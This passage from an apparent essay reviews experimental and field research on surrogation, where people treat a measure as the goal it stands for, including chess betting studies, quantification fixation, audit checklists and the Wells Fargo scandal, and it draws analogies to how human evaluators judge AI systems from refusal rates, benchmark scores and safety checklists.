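This result fits the theory of attribute substitution, since concrete ideas come to mind more easily, but it doesn't show that a substitution took place. A phrase about a survey score is probably more concrete than one about satisfaction, so much of the result may come from the wording. People could find a measure easier to picture than an objective and still remember that the two are different.

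The result about effort is more directly relevant to surrogation. More brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation, and the researchers conclude that this "affirms the notion that increased cognitive involvement can reduce surrogation". That is a causal claim based on a correlation, because the researchers measured response times but did not manipulate them. Careful people may both answer slowly and keep the objective in mind, in which case making careless people take longer would not reduce surrogation.

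Avoiding surrogation could also be the cause of longer response times rather than the result. A participant who already treats the survey score as satisfaction has nothing to weigh up and can answer at once, while one who sees a conflict between the two needs time to resolve it. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning half the participants to wait for a minute with the material before answering. If those who waited surrogated less, the extra time would be the likely cause.

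### Chess players who explained their bets

Bentley's chess experiment is the most informative of the group. Players bet for themselves, then for a boss, then for themselves again. Strategic Finance describes several other features of the design that affect how much we can conclude from it.

Some players acted as employees and others as bosses. In each phase, an employee studied ten boards, bet on white or black, and wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. The boss compared four employees at a time before dividing the bonus, and did not see the engine scores or the game results.

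Bentley had two groups of employees do the same writing. One group knew that the boss would read their explanations, and the other knew that the boss would not.

Let a player's bias, her average bet on material boards minus her average bet on positional ones, be B₁ in the phase before the boss, B₂ in the phase with the boss and B₃ in the phase afterwards. The two quantities of interest are

operational distortion = B₂ − B₁

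surrogation = B₃ − B₁.

Suppose, for illustration, that a player bets 10 cents more on material boards at first, 25 cents more while working for the boss, and 20 cents more after the boss has gone. Her operational distortion is the 15-cent increase while working for the boss. The 10 cents of that increase that remain afterwards are the evidence of surrogation.

The boards with engine scores of 4.34 and 4.36 are nearly equal for a computer, but a human player may find it easier to win with extra pieces than with a better position. Betting somewhat more on the material board could therefore be reasonable. A player who does so for this reason should show about the same bias in all three phases, so measuring changes between phases instead of levels removes it.

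Only the employees whose explanations went unread developed the lasting bias towards material. Employees whose explanations the boss could read bet as they had before, created as much value for the boss as they had for themselves, and showed no surrogation in the last phase.

A bias that persists after players stop working for the boss meets all four conditions of the working test, because the players could see the whole board and gained nothing by following the count. Being too tired to look closely at positions by the last phase is also an unlikely explanation, since both groups had studied twenty boards and written twenty explanations, but only one ended up with a greater bias. The players hadn't learned anything about chess that would justify the change either, because working for the boss taught them what the boss could see, which has nothing to do with which side is winning.

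Habit is harder to rule out, because only the employees with unread explanations had practised betting by the material count and could have carried the practice into the last phase. They might have kept doing this for a while without forming any new belief about material. The effect was stronger among people who value consistency, which favours a change of belief, but either a habit or a belief could produce the same ten bets.

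Distortion accounted for part of the effect on surrogation in Bentley's data, as one would expect if behaviour comes before belief. Random assignment supports the claims that an unread explanation led to more distortion and, afterwards, to more bias. It gives less support to the link between distortion and belief, since Bentley did not assign levels of distortion. Players who already half believed in material might have been quicker to bet on it for the boss and slower to stop.

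Explaining their bets protected players from the bias only when the boss could read the explanations. Putting reasons into words was not enough, since the players who distorted their bets had also done so, ten times per phase. If the boss could read why a player had bet heavily on a side with no extra pieces, the player didn't have to worry that the bet would look foolish, and so had no motive to bet by the count. Players who hadn't distorted their bets had nothing to rationalise later. A comment box that no supervisor opens would recreate the condition in which the bias grew.

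### How much weight the experiments can bear

Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that surrogation exists. Using quite different tasks, Choi and colleagues and Bentley both found that people kept following a measure when they were no longer paid for it. The evidence for any particular effect size is much weaker.

Small samples are one reason. Suppose the true effect of pay on choices is half a standard deviation, and a researcher compares 40 people on a bonus with 40 on fixed pay. The experiment would find a statistically significant effect only about 60% of the time. The significant results would average about 0.65 standard deviations, because overestimates are more likely than underestimates to reach significance. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers see the inflated figure. This is the winner's curse again, with experiments in place of AI systems. Akinyele's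 effect is too large to be explained by luck alone, but the true effect of pay in that task could well be smaller than one standard deviation.

Another reason for caution is that the participants may not be managers. About 84% of Akinyele's online workers had more than five years of work experience, and nearly half had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, but the sample description does not give their years of management experience. Students also often play managers in accounting research. Trottier and Gordon (2016) tested this practice by repeating with students an experiment that other researchers had run with senior managers in financial reporting. The students' answers differed significantly from the managers' answers, but both led to the same conclusion. This is mildly reassuring about the direction of an effect but less so about its size, and it is a single experiment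 on a different question.

A student or online worker who plays a plant manager for 15 minutes has little knowledge to check the figures against, and may follow them because she has nothing better to go on. Bentley avoided this problem by using chess, a task for which he could recruit people with real expertise. Experienced players can see a positional advantage on the board. His players still surrogated to some extent, so any protection their expertise gave them was incomplete.

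The research community is small. William Tayler co-wrote both papers by Choi and colleagues, as well as *Surrogation Fundamentals* and the brain-imaging study. *Surrogation Fundamentals* shares all four of its authors with the imaging study, and three of that study's five authors are at Brigham Young University. In their acknowledgements, Black and colleagues thank both Bentley and Bloomfield, who proposed the link with cognitive dissonance. None of this is improper, but researchers who work together may share tasks, scoring methods and assumptions about what counts as surrogation. If they do, their errors are correlated, like those of raters who use the same guide, and their four papers provide less confirmation than four from unconnected teams would.

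Some evidence comes from researchers elsewhere. Akinyele worked at the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2023), a study from two universities in Sydney, found that more flexible measurement systems reduced surrogation under certain business conditions. These experiments used new tasks to study new questions, so they help show that the effect is not peculiar to one scenario, but not whether the original results would hold in an exact replication with a larger sample. The choice of task matters a good deal because, as the water plant case shows, a researcher can reproduce the effect of pay without reproducing the confusion between measure and construct. For the imaging study, at least, others can check the analysis, because Black and colleagues have made their data files available.

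Decision researchers reached a related conclusion in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*. People evaluated options described by a proxy, a feature that matters only because it is connected to something they care about. Nearly all of them gave the proxy more weight than expected utility theory prescribes. (Under that theory, a person values each option by its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.) The bias was large enough to cause a substantial loss in a simulated policy decision.

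The researchers compared three explanations of the bias, and the best-fitting one differs from those usually offered for surrogation. People seemed to weight a proxy by how important the underlying objective was, without working out how much of the objective each unit of the proxy would bring. In the model of the careful overseer, for example, an extra point on the safety test raises expected safety by only half a point, so if a point of safety is worth $10 million, a point on the test is worth $5 million. Someone who reasons that the score must count heavily because safety is extremely important will value the point on the test at closer to $10 million. On this account, people may overrate a measure most when the construct matters most to them. A conscientious reviewer might therefore rely too heavily on a safety score because she cares about safety.

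### Acting on a measure and judging someone else's work

Most participants in these experiments chose a water treatment or placed a bet, and the measure related to their own performance. Evaluators of AI systems usually receive a score for a system that other people built and have to judge how good the system is. We can't tell from these experiments whether this difference in role makes surrogation more or less likely.

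An outside evaluator could be less prone to surrogation than a manager or more prone to it, depending on the cause. If people come to believe in measures because they have spent months pursuing them, an outside evaluator should start with an advantage, since she has nothing to justify. She may lose it after approving a few systems based on their scores. If people follow measures because the construct is hard to bring to mind, she may be worse off than a manager, because a shop manager meets customers and can picture a dissatisfied one, while an evaluator with a table of test results may never have seen the system in use.

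Of the participants described here, only the bosses in Bentley's experiment judged other people's work. They could not see the boards, so their case does not meet the second condition of the working test and can't settle the question.

Bentley's employees may be the better comparison for people who review AI systems. They had to judge which of two other people was winning a chess game, and they could see both the whole board and a simple count. A reviewer who has a set of transcripts and a refusal rate has a similar task. The employees' bias grew when they worked for someone who could see only the count and the bets, not their reasons for disagreeing with the count. A reviewer's superior may likewise see only the refusal rate and the reviewer's judgment.

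## Experiments on people who judge: numbers and audit checklists

Two lines of research put participants in roughly the position of an AI evaluator, who judges other people's work. In one, people choose between options when only some of the relevant qualities are given as numbers. In the other, auditors judge a company's accounts after filling in a checklist. Many of these tasks have no agreed right answer, so the researchers changed something that shouldn't affect the judgment and checked whether it did.

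### When only one quality comes as a number

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers filed their predictions and analysis plans before collecting data. The main paper covers 8 experiments with 9,303 participants, and the supplement another 13 with 13,936. Participants typically chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. One respect was shown as a number and the other in words, icons or bars, with the format assigned at random. Participants chose an option more often when its advantage was shown as a number. The researchers call this quantification fixation. It appeared in 20 of the 21 experiments, and the remaining one tested a possible explanation.

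In one experiment, 2,000 online participants imagined they were managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. Engineer A had a 95% likelihood of advancing through the ranks and a 70% likelihood of staying with the firm. For Engineer B, the likelihoods were 80% and 90%. Some participants saw phrases in place of some or all of the percentages, such as "almost certain" for 95% and "likely" for 70%. These participants had a key that translated each phrase into its percentage, so everyone had the same information.

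| What participants saw as numbers | Share who promoted engineer A |
|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Neither | 32.7% |

The last two groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.104), so people chose in much the same way when both qualities came in the same format. Giving a number to only one quality changed their choices considerably. The gap between the first two groups implies that at least 22 people in 100, subject to sampling error, would have chosen differently if the other quality had been given the number.

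This can happen even when people take the words into account. Suppose a manager cares equally about a point of advancement and a point of retention. Engineer A leads B by 15 points on advancement and trails by 20 on retention, so the manager should promote B. But if only advancement is given as a number, and she weights it more than 20/15 (about 1.33) times as heavily as retention, she will promote A. A manager who cares much more about retention would still choose B, which may be why most participants did.

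The bias can also cost people money. In another experiment, 1,000 participants each hired an online worker and earned 5 cents for every trivia question the worker answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and an angle-judging game, one as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. Participants chose the candidate with the better maths score 66.5% of the time when maths scores were shown as numbers, and 54.5% of the time when angle scores were. Maths scores were the better predictor of trivia performance, so the bias helped participants who saw those scores as numbers. Participants who saw the angle scores as numbers earned 6% less.

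### Why the number counts for more

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and how easy it feels, to use information to judge differences. Subtracting 80 from 95 is easy, but to compare "almost certain" with "very good chance", a person has to look up both phrases before subtracting or rely on a vague impression.

If this is right, numbers that are hard to compare should lose their advantage. To test this, researchers asked 2,000 participants to choose between two park proposals, one with more benefit to the community and one that was more efficient. Some saw easy scores (75/100 and 25/100), while others saw the same fractions as awkward scores (51/68 and 23/92). With easy scores, 84.1% chose the high-benefit park when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With awkward scores, the figures were 72.7% and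 78.4%, so the effect disappeared and, if anything, reversed. A second experiment with different scores also found that awkward numbers weakened the effect.

The effect was also larger among people who were more comfortable with numbers. A representative sample of 602 American adults chose which of two charities would receive a dollar. The choice of number shifted their decisions by 30 percentage points on average, and by about 10 points more for each step up a six-point comfort scale. Their skill with numbers made no detectable difference, though the researchers measured it with only four questions.

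Several other explanations had less support. One was that supplying a number might imply that it matters, as in the experiments on managers, but people's reports showed no sign of this inference. When 500 people compared restaurants, 72.4% named cost as the more important consideration when cost was given as a number, and 76.4% did when travel time was.

The idea that a measure draws attention away from other evidence is also a weaker explanation. In a hotel experiment, participants correctly recalled 93.3% of the facts they had seen as numbers and 91.7% of those they had seen as icons, so they had evidently taken in the information they underweighted. However, a reviewer with a long file of transcripts can overlook far more than someone with four facts on a screen.

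More time and better information didn't remove the bias either. It persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds while evaluating the options, but everyone in that experiment had to wait, so we can't tell whether waiting reduced it. In an experiment in the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, 77.6% of participants correctly saw that the gap between the options was the same size on both qualities. Drawing their attention to the size of the gaps made no difference.

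Evaluators often judge a single system without comparing it to another. In the closest experiment, 1,000 people each looked at one hotel and decided whether to book it. For an expensive, highly rated hotel, 72.4% booked when the rating was shown as a number and 40.2% when the price was. For a cheap hotel with a middling rating, the figures were 49.6% and 45.4%, too close to count as a difference. Showing an attribute as a number can therefore affect how people judge a single option, but it doesn't always.

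### From promotions to benchmark tables

These experiments meet most of the working test for surrogation. Participants had the competing information in front of them, their choices followed the number anyway, and they gained nothing by following it. The experiments fall short on the first condition because, although both engineers were assessed on advancement and retention, nobody had designated either assessment as the measure of who deserved promotion. Participants gave one assessment extra weight because it was presented as a number, so the number worked more like a cue.

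An evaluator who relies on a 98% refusal rate and gives the transcripts little weight may therefore just find the rate easier to compare, without ever having confused it with safety. An experimenter could test this by showing some evaluators the percentage and others the same result as 637 out of 650. Both are the same designated measure, so if evaluators relied less on the count, ease of comparison would explain at least part of their reliance on the percentage.

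No participant in these experiments judged an AI system, so applying the results to AI evaluation is inference. Someone choosing between two versions of a model, given a benchmark table and a written account of each version's failures, would probably favour the version with the better benchmark scores. Because the table is all numbers, the bias would mainly lead people to give the written accounts too little weight. The effect might be strongest among staff who are most comfortable with numbers, and AI companies employ many such people.

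This prediction could be wrong for two reasons. Developers who work with a benchmark every day may know how little a two-point lead means, while the participants had no such experience with their scores. Chang and colleagues also suggest that people may deliberately give numbers less weight when quantifying something feels distasteful, as in moral trade-offs. Judging how often a model may give dangerous advice could be such a case.

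### A checklist about something else

A checklist can change an unrelated judgement. In *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (2013), van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker describe an experiment with 55 auditors from two Dutch offices of one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors had an average of five years of experience. Each read two cases about a fictitious company and rated how acceptable its accounting was.

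In the first case, the company owned a patent that was valued in its books at €12 million but had lost value. The company could have sold it for €11 million after costs or earned an estimated €9 million by using it. Management chose the lower figure and recorded a loss of €3 million instead of €1 million. The managers had already missed their bonus that year, and a larger loss now would make later profits look better. In the second case, a company in danger of breaching its loan terms booked a profit on an unfinished building project, although the project's costs had exceeded expectations in the first two years. In both cases, the researchers had management use its discretion as aggressively as it could without explicitly breaking any standard.

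Half the auditors first completed a disclosure checklist taken from one that firms use. It had 14 items for the patent and 11 for the building project, and the auditors marked whether the accounts contained each required statement. For example, they checked whether the company had disclosed which of the two valuations it used, but no item covered whether it had picked the right one. The researchers also told half the auditors that management had hired them and the other half that an independent audit committee had.

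| Average acceptability (0 to 10) | No checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Patent, hired by management | 3.77 | 6.93 |
| Patent, hired by audit committee | 4.67 | 5.46 |
| Building project, hired by management | 3.69 | 6.57 |
| Building project, hired by audit committee | 4.67 | 4.92 |

Across both kinds of client, the average rating for the patent was 4.25 without the checklist and 6.22 with it (F = 12.82, p = 0.001). For the building project, the averages were 4.21 and 5.78 (F = 10.78, p = 0.002). The client made no significant difference overall, but the checklist had a larger effect on auditors hired by management (p = 0.023 for the patent and 0.019 for the project).

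The four groups had only 13 to 15 auditors each, so these effect sizes are very uncertain. For the patent, the checklist raised ratings by about 2.4 points more among auditors working for management than among those working for the committee (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 4.6, calculated from the published figures). Among auditors working for the committee, the checklist's effect is indistinguishable from zero in both cases. The evidence that the checklist made auditors lenient therefore comes mostly from those working for management. The journal version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2018), also emphasizes this group.

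In the 2013 paper, auditors without a checklist were slightly more lenient when they answered to the committee than when they answered to management, though the difference could be chance. The ratings don't show that auditors who answer to a committee "concentrate more fiercely" on whether the accounts are true and fair, as van Rinsum writes in a popular account for Rotterdam School of Management (2017).

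When asked afterwards how they had worked, all four groups of auditors agreed to about the same extent that they had looked at the accounting very critically. If the checklist made them less critical, they hadn't noticed. An organisation may therefore learn little by asking its evaluators whether they were thorough.

### Why ticking boxes might soften a judgement

Van Rinsum and colleagues draw partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a decision aid. People with this bias make errors of commission, following the aid's advice despite better evidence against it, and errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid didn't prompt them to look for it. The checklist contained no advice about valuing patents, so omission fits better here. An auditor could complete all 14 items without being prompted to check whether €9 million was the right figure.

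They also cite the dilution effect, in which irrelevant evidence weakens the influence of relevant evidence. A dozen ticks for proper disclosure might weaken an auditor's doubts about the valuation. But dilution makes judgements less extreme. On the patent, auditors working for management averaged 3.77 without the checklist and 6.93 with it, so their average went from 1.23 below the scale's midpoint of 5 to 1.93 above it. Dilution could explain a move towards the midpoint but can't easily explain one that goes so far past it.

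A bias towards the client best explains the difference between clients. Auditors may want to reach a conclusion that the people who hired them will accept, and a satisfactory checklist gives them a way to justify it. This would also explain why auditors working for management weren't lenient without the checklist, since they had no such justification.

If the auditors mistook complete disclosure for acceptable accounting, as a surrogation account holds, those who found more items missing should have given lower ratings. Checklist users on average marked about two of the 14 patent items and nearly three of the 11 project items as not disclosed, but the number they marked had no significant correlation with their ratings. The sample of 27 checklist users was too small to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, filling in the checklist seems to have mattered more than the result, which is not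 what surrogation would predict.

The working test supports the same conclusion. The first condition fails because the checklist measured disclosure, and nobody had designated it as a measure of whether the accounting was acceptable. The second holds because the case descriptions set out the dubious choices. The third holds only loosely, given the missing correlation. As for the fourth, the auditors answered anonymously and had nothing real to gain, but the effect was largest among those imagining a client who stood to gain.

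### Checklists for finding fraud

Other audit checklists directly address what the auditor has to judge. Firms use fraud checklists, which list warning signs such as a weak board of directors, to help auditors assess the risk that a client has falsified its accounts.

Pincus tested such a checklist in 1989 on two cases, one with fraud and one without. According to Wood's summary in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, the checklist made no significant difference in the case without fraud, but in the case with fraud, auditors who used it rated the risk lower than auditors who didn't. Pincus suggested that the checklist users may have considered fewer relevant facts, and that they may also have given equal weight to good, neutral and bad signs, while auditors without a checklist looked for the bad ones.

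Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found a similar result with 69 auditors and a real fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditors with a standard risk checklist again rated the risk lower. Those given a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures, planned procedures that were less effective at finding the fraud, judged against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts. They were no more willing than the others to consult fraud specialists, so they didn't make up for the weaker plan by seeking help. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more inclined to consult specialists, so a checklist that lowers the rating may also make consultation less likely.

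Wood tested whether dilution was the reason, using 140 senior auditors from Big Four firms with an average of a little over three years of experience. Some read only relevant facts about a client, and others read irrelevant facts as well. The irrelevant facts lowered fraud risk ratings more among auditors who had a checklist of warning signs. Wood's explanation is that the checklist encourages auditors to match the client against a picture of a typical fraudulent firm. Any fact that doesn't match then seems reassuring, even one with no bearing on fraud, such as the client's paid holidays.

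Earlier research that Wood cites found that irrelevant facts did not dilute the judgements of partners and experienced managers. Experience may therefore offer some protection, although it did not fully protect Bentley's chess players.

The fraud experiments come closer than the disclosure experiment to meeting the four conditions. A fraud checklist is a designated measure of fraud risk, the case materials contained other evidence, and the auditors apparently had nothing to gain from a low rating. But we don't know whether each auditor's rating followed her own completed checklist. If the fraudulent company matched few of the listed warning signs, the auditors may have trusted a reassuring checklist over the rest of the file, as surrogation predicts. If it matched many and they still rated the risk low, they were not following the checklist, and dilution or inattention would be better explanations.

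Van Rinsum and colleagues also review experiments in which decision aids helped auditors. Auditors with a questionnaire about a company's internal controls found more weaknesses than those without one. In another experiment, an aid that made auditors consider the harm a favourable opinion might do got them to demand a write-down of obsolete stock against the client's wishes. A checklist is probably most useful when the task is to find the things on it, and riskier when the auditor has to give an overall verdict that depends on things it omits. Fraud is hard to catch with any standard list, because the people committing it can learn what signs auditors look for and hide them.

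### A completed safety checklist

Applying these results to AI again takes inference. Suppose an evaluator receives a developer's safety report with a completed checklist, which confirms that the report covers the test methods, the refusal rate and the known failures. The checklist doesn't show whether those failures are tolerable. If the audit results also hold for AI, she will judge the failures more leniently than she would without the checklist, especially if the developer hired her. A checklist of warning signs in the model's behaviour could also mislead her if the model is dangerous in a way that isn't listed.

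Van Rinsum's auditors filled in the checklist themselves, unlike someone who receives a completed one. If ticking the boxes makes people less critical, a completed checklist may affect her less. Or it may affect her more, because she hasn't looked for the disclosures herself and has to take the ticks on trust. An experimenter could test this by giving the same safety report to three groups of evaluators: one without a checklist, one that fills it in, and one that receives it already completed. Varying who appears to have hired the evaluators would show whether the checklist misleads them by itself or mainly gives them an excuse. These experiments can't show what auditors of AI do in practice.

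## Evidence from working organisations

Participants in a laboratory follow a measure for an hour or so and have little to lose, whereas employees may follow one for years, with their pay and careers depending on it. Employees therefore have more time to forget what the measure stands for, but also more reason to pursue it even when they remember. Field evidence can show how much damage a measure does in practice, but it is usually worse than laboratory evidence at showing what people believed.

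### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo is the standard example of surrogation. The bank tracked cross-selling, the number of products, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards, that the average customer held. The chief executive, John Stumpf, pushed for eight per customer, according to IMD's *Wells Fargo when eight wasn't great*. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees opened accounts that customers had not requested. The bank paid regulators $185 million in 2016, and the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorised accounts at up to 2.1 million. Later reports give 3.5 million.

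William Tayler, one of Choi's co-authors, and Michael Harris interpreted the scandal as surrogation in a 2019 article that the NZ Herald republished in shortened form. They argue that the bank's strategy was to build long-term customer relationships, and that cross-selling, which was only its measure of this, replaced it. They cite the bank's earnings report for the third quarter of 2016, which distinguishes the "cross-sell metric" from the "strategic focus". But the bank published that report after the scandal broke. The Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Could the Wells Fargo debacle have been predicted?* quotes the bank's annual report for 2005, which describes its "primary strategy" as satisfying customers' financial needs and "through cross-selling" earning all of their business. Cross-selling was apparently part of the strategy as well as a measure of it, so even the first condition of the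 working test is debatable.

The best evidence about what employees were thinking comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), from an inquiry by the bank's independent directors. Their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and read 1,341 internal records on employees who had lost their jobs or resigned over sales misconduct. Most of these employees had admitted the misconduct. They often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses, and other witnesses said that many staff feared punishment or dismissal if they missed their goals. People who have lost their jobs have a motive to blame their managers, and the lawyers didn't choose the records at random, but they found other evidence consistent with these accounts.

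The way the employees cheated is better evidence of what they believed than their excuses are. Some moved money from a customer's existing account into a new one to make the new one look used. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't survey customers who might give a low score. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts. An employee who moves money to make an account look used knows that the customer isn't using it. This is operational distortion, and there is little sign that these employees had confused the number of accounts with a good customer relationship. Some may have come to believe in the measure later, as Bentley's chess players seem to have done, but nobody recorded their beliefs before and after.

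Senior managers also knew about the gap, and they chose volume over quality. Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the branch network, warned Stumpf in 2004 that relying on one measure would produce "low value, unfunded bad cross sell". Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the sales goals, told a colleague in 2012 that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's saying that "high goals increase the percentage of cheating". Many witnesses said he also thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. The head of the Arizona branches told a subordinate to keep the share of new accounts with money in them above 87.5%, but warned against the "opportunity costs" of aiming for 100%.

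The fourth condition is not met at any level of the bank. In early 2012 a branch banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Sales also counted towards regional presidents' bonuses. Harris and Tayler acknowledge that pay, quotas and a permissive culture are rival explanations, but reply that all three depended on the bank's measurement system. That is true, but distorting work to raise a measure also requires a measure, so their reply doesn't favour surrogation over distortion.

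### The 1% who lost their jobs

The top executives' interpretation of another number shows a mistaken belief more clearly. In late 2013 Stumpf asked how many employees the bank was dismissing for sales violations and was told about 1,000 a year, or 1% of branch network staff. According to the Wells Fargo inquiry, he took this to mean that 99% were doing their jobs correctly. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low.

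The dismissal rate covered only the people the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in ten, for example, dismissing 1% of staff would mean that 10% were breaking the rules. The executives had reasons to suspect that the true rate of dishonesty was higher, including complaints from staff and customers, but they treated the two rates as the same. This looks more like surrogation than anything in the branches does. However, the case is undecided on the working test, because nobody seems to have designated the dismissal rate as a measure of honesty, and executives who had built their careers on the sales model had strong reason to welcome good news.

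The executives would not have seen the problem in the figures they liked to watch. When consultants removed every account that customers had never put money into, the cross-selling figure fell by at most 0.02 in any quarter, for example from 6.16 to 6.14 products. Removing the other suspect accounts and credit cards as well lowered it by at most 0.04. Customer surveys also looked good, but employees were interfering with them. One branch manager and her staff caused at least 192 customers' phone numbers to be deleted.

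In the earlier model of oversight, a second signal helps because its errors are independent of the first signal's errors. The errors were linked at Wells Fargo, where the pressure that inflated sales also led staff to keep unhappy customers out of the surveys. A safety reviewer would have a similar problem if the team that tuned a model for a test also picked the transcripts she saw. The bank did have a better signal in the share of new accounts that customers put money into, which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 while the sales goals kept rising.

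### Dashboards that replace the strategy

Some executives want their staff to treat the measures as the strategy. For *The Diffusion Of Digital Dashboards* (2013), Reinking interviewed 27 managers from 24 organisations, 20 of whom used, serviced or designed dashboards, screens that show a manager's key figures at a glance. Reinking, Arnold and Sutton later developed the study into an article on why executives introduce dashboards. In the organisations that tied dashboards to strategy, a small group at the top turned the strategy into a few measures, put them on the dashboards, and gave other managers little freedom to change them.

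Reinking gives the example of a bank that wants high credit quality. Because credit quality is complicated, a lending manager may go by simpler figures, such as the borrower's cash flow and the owner's personal credit score. She can approve loans without knowing how the executives arrived at these figures. A manager at a multinational financial firm made a similar point about an office clerk in Japan. The clerk had no reason to care about a strategy devised in New York to lower unit costs, but she cared about getting each trade ticket right because mistakes lowered her score. He thought convincing her that the score mattered was enough to bring those costs down.

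Reinking calls this strategy surrogation, but much of it doesn't pass the working test. The clerk is just following instructions. She can't lose sight of a strategy that nobody explained to her, and she has no information about how her score differs from it. The lending manager would be surrogating if she learned that a borrower with an excellent credit score was about to lose his main customer, and approved the loan anyway because she took the score to be credit quality.

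The evidence that such dashboards improve performance is weak because it consists of what managers said about their own work. Reinking, Arnold and Sutton (2020) followed up the interviews with a survey of 323 managers, which supported the earlier conclusions but again relied on managers' own views of performance. Self-assessment is especially unreliable here because a manager who has confused the measure with the strategy will think she is doing well whenever the measure goes up. Surrogation could therefore produce favourable answers even if it were harming the firm. In *Synthesizing Enterprise Data Through Digital Dashboards to Strategically Align Performance*, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton conclude, with suitable caution, that intentional surrogation "may have beneficial effects" at lower operational levels.

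### When surrogation lower down could pay

There is still a sensible argument for surrogation. Explaining a strategy to thousands of employees takes time, they will interpret it differently, and most of them can't change it anyway. Shared measures let managers in different countries discuss the same figures and work in the same direction.

Suppose that following the measure without further thought saves an amount s on each decision. In a share p of decisions the measure and the strategy conflict, and following the measure then costs L. Surrogation pays if

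s > p × L.

If surrogation saves $2 per decision (s) and loses $100 each time the measure conflicts with the strategy (L), it is worthwhile when they conflict in 1% of decisions, because the average loss is then only $1 per decision. At 5%, the average loss is $5, which is more than the saving. The conflict rate (p) will probably rise as people find easier ways to improve the measure, and employees who judge their work by the measure won't notice. Someone above them therefore has to keep checking the gap between the measure and the strategy, and must be able to change the measure.

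Reinking's interviews partly support this condition. One manager said that senior managers have to be accountable for how they turn strategy into measures. Reinking also found that people made the most use of dashboards that served as "interactive" controls, a term from earlier research for systems whose data and assumptions managers continually debate.

Regional managers at Wells Fargo complained for years that the bank's sales goals produced accounts customers didn't need. The top executives treated the complaints as haggling over targets, and Tolstedt told one regional manager to stop talking to the bank's chief risk officer. If the regional managers had surrogated too, there would have been even fewer warnings. People lower down in an organisation are often the first to see that a measure is failing, because they meet the customers. An organisation that encourages them to surrogate may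 lose that information.

By analogy, an AI company could reasonably ask its raters to apply a rating guide literally so that their ratings are consistent. But the raters are also the ones who see useless answers score well. The company would need to collect these examples from them and have someone use them to revise the guide.

### A bank that gave supervisors the numbers

Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, analysed an experiment at a German retail bank with more than 250 branches, where each branch manager evaluated the staff and divided a bonus pool among them. The managers couldn't see how much profit each employee brought in, so they relied on their own impressions. From July to December 2003, the bank gave these figures to the managers of 23 branches, chosen at random from groups of similar branches. It told them to set individual profit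 targets and allocate bonuses accordingly, while managers elsewhere carried on as before.

| Product | Share of profit beforehand | Effect, all branches | Effect, small branches | Effect, larger branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 92% | No clear change | −2.8% | No clear change |
| Investment products | 6% | +18% | +28% | +15% |
| Building-society savings plans | 1% | +42% | No clear change | +52% |
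| Credit cards | 2% | +10% (weak evidence) | No clear change | +11% (weak evidence) |
| Total | 100% | +2.0% | No clear change | +2.6% |

The shares are averages for the comparison branches. Small branches have the equivalent of six or fewer full-time employees. The effects are approximate percentages, and the figures for savings plans are especially uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for total profit is about 0.2% to 3.8%.

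Manthei and Sliwka explain the pattern with a model in which a supervisor with limited time monitors loans, because they bring in the most profit, and loses track of the other products. Employees then neglect those products until the new figures make that work visible. On this account, supervisors relying on their own judgement missed part of the work, and the measure corrected this. A reviewer who distrusts scores and relies on her impressions of a chatbot could also miss parts of its behaviour.

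In small branches, where every employee sold every product, staff put more effort into investments partly by putting less into loans. At the average profit shares in the table, a 28% rise in investment profits adds about 1.6% to total profit, while a 2.8% fall in loan profits removes about 2.5%. After the bank announced the change, staff in the 23 branches arranged about 11% more customer appointments, but profits didn't rise significantly until the tracking began. Manthei and Sliwka infer that employees held back some sales until those sales would count.

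The experiment doesn't show whether the supervisors surrogated, because the researchers had no data on individual appraisals or bonuses. Sales could have risen whether supervisors divided the bonus pool strictly by profit or also considered time spent helping colleagues. The profit figures were also unusually comprehensive, and Manthei and Sliwka caution that a narrower set could have caused other distortions. A refusal rate measures safety much more narrowly than these figures measured an employee's contribution to profit.

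### Separating belief from incentive

None of this field evidence separates what people believed from what they stood to gain. Wells Fargo combined its measure with quotas and threats. Reinking and colleagues asked managers how well they performed, but didn't test whether the managers could still tell the measure from the strategy. The German bank changed the supervisors' information, the staff's targets and the basis for bonuses at once. Firms can vary these factors separately, as a retail chain did in an experiment with review meetings and bonuses.

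To isolate belief, a firm would need a record of each evaluator's judgements, the score she saw and the other evidence in the file. It would also need a later outcome that nobody had used as a target, such as whether a customer still used the account after a year. Let M be the score, S a rating of the other evidence, J the evaluator's forecast and C the outcome. The firm could then estimate two equations:

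J = a + w₁M + w₂S

C = c + v₁M + v₂S.

The weights v₁ and v₂ measure how well each kind of evidence predicts the outcome, and w₁ and w₂ measure how much the evaluator relies on each. If both kinds predict the outcome equally well but she gives the score three times as much weight as the other evidence, she is relying on the score too much.

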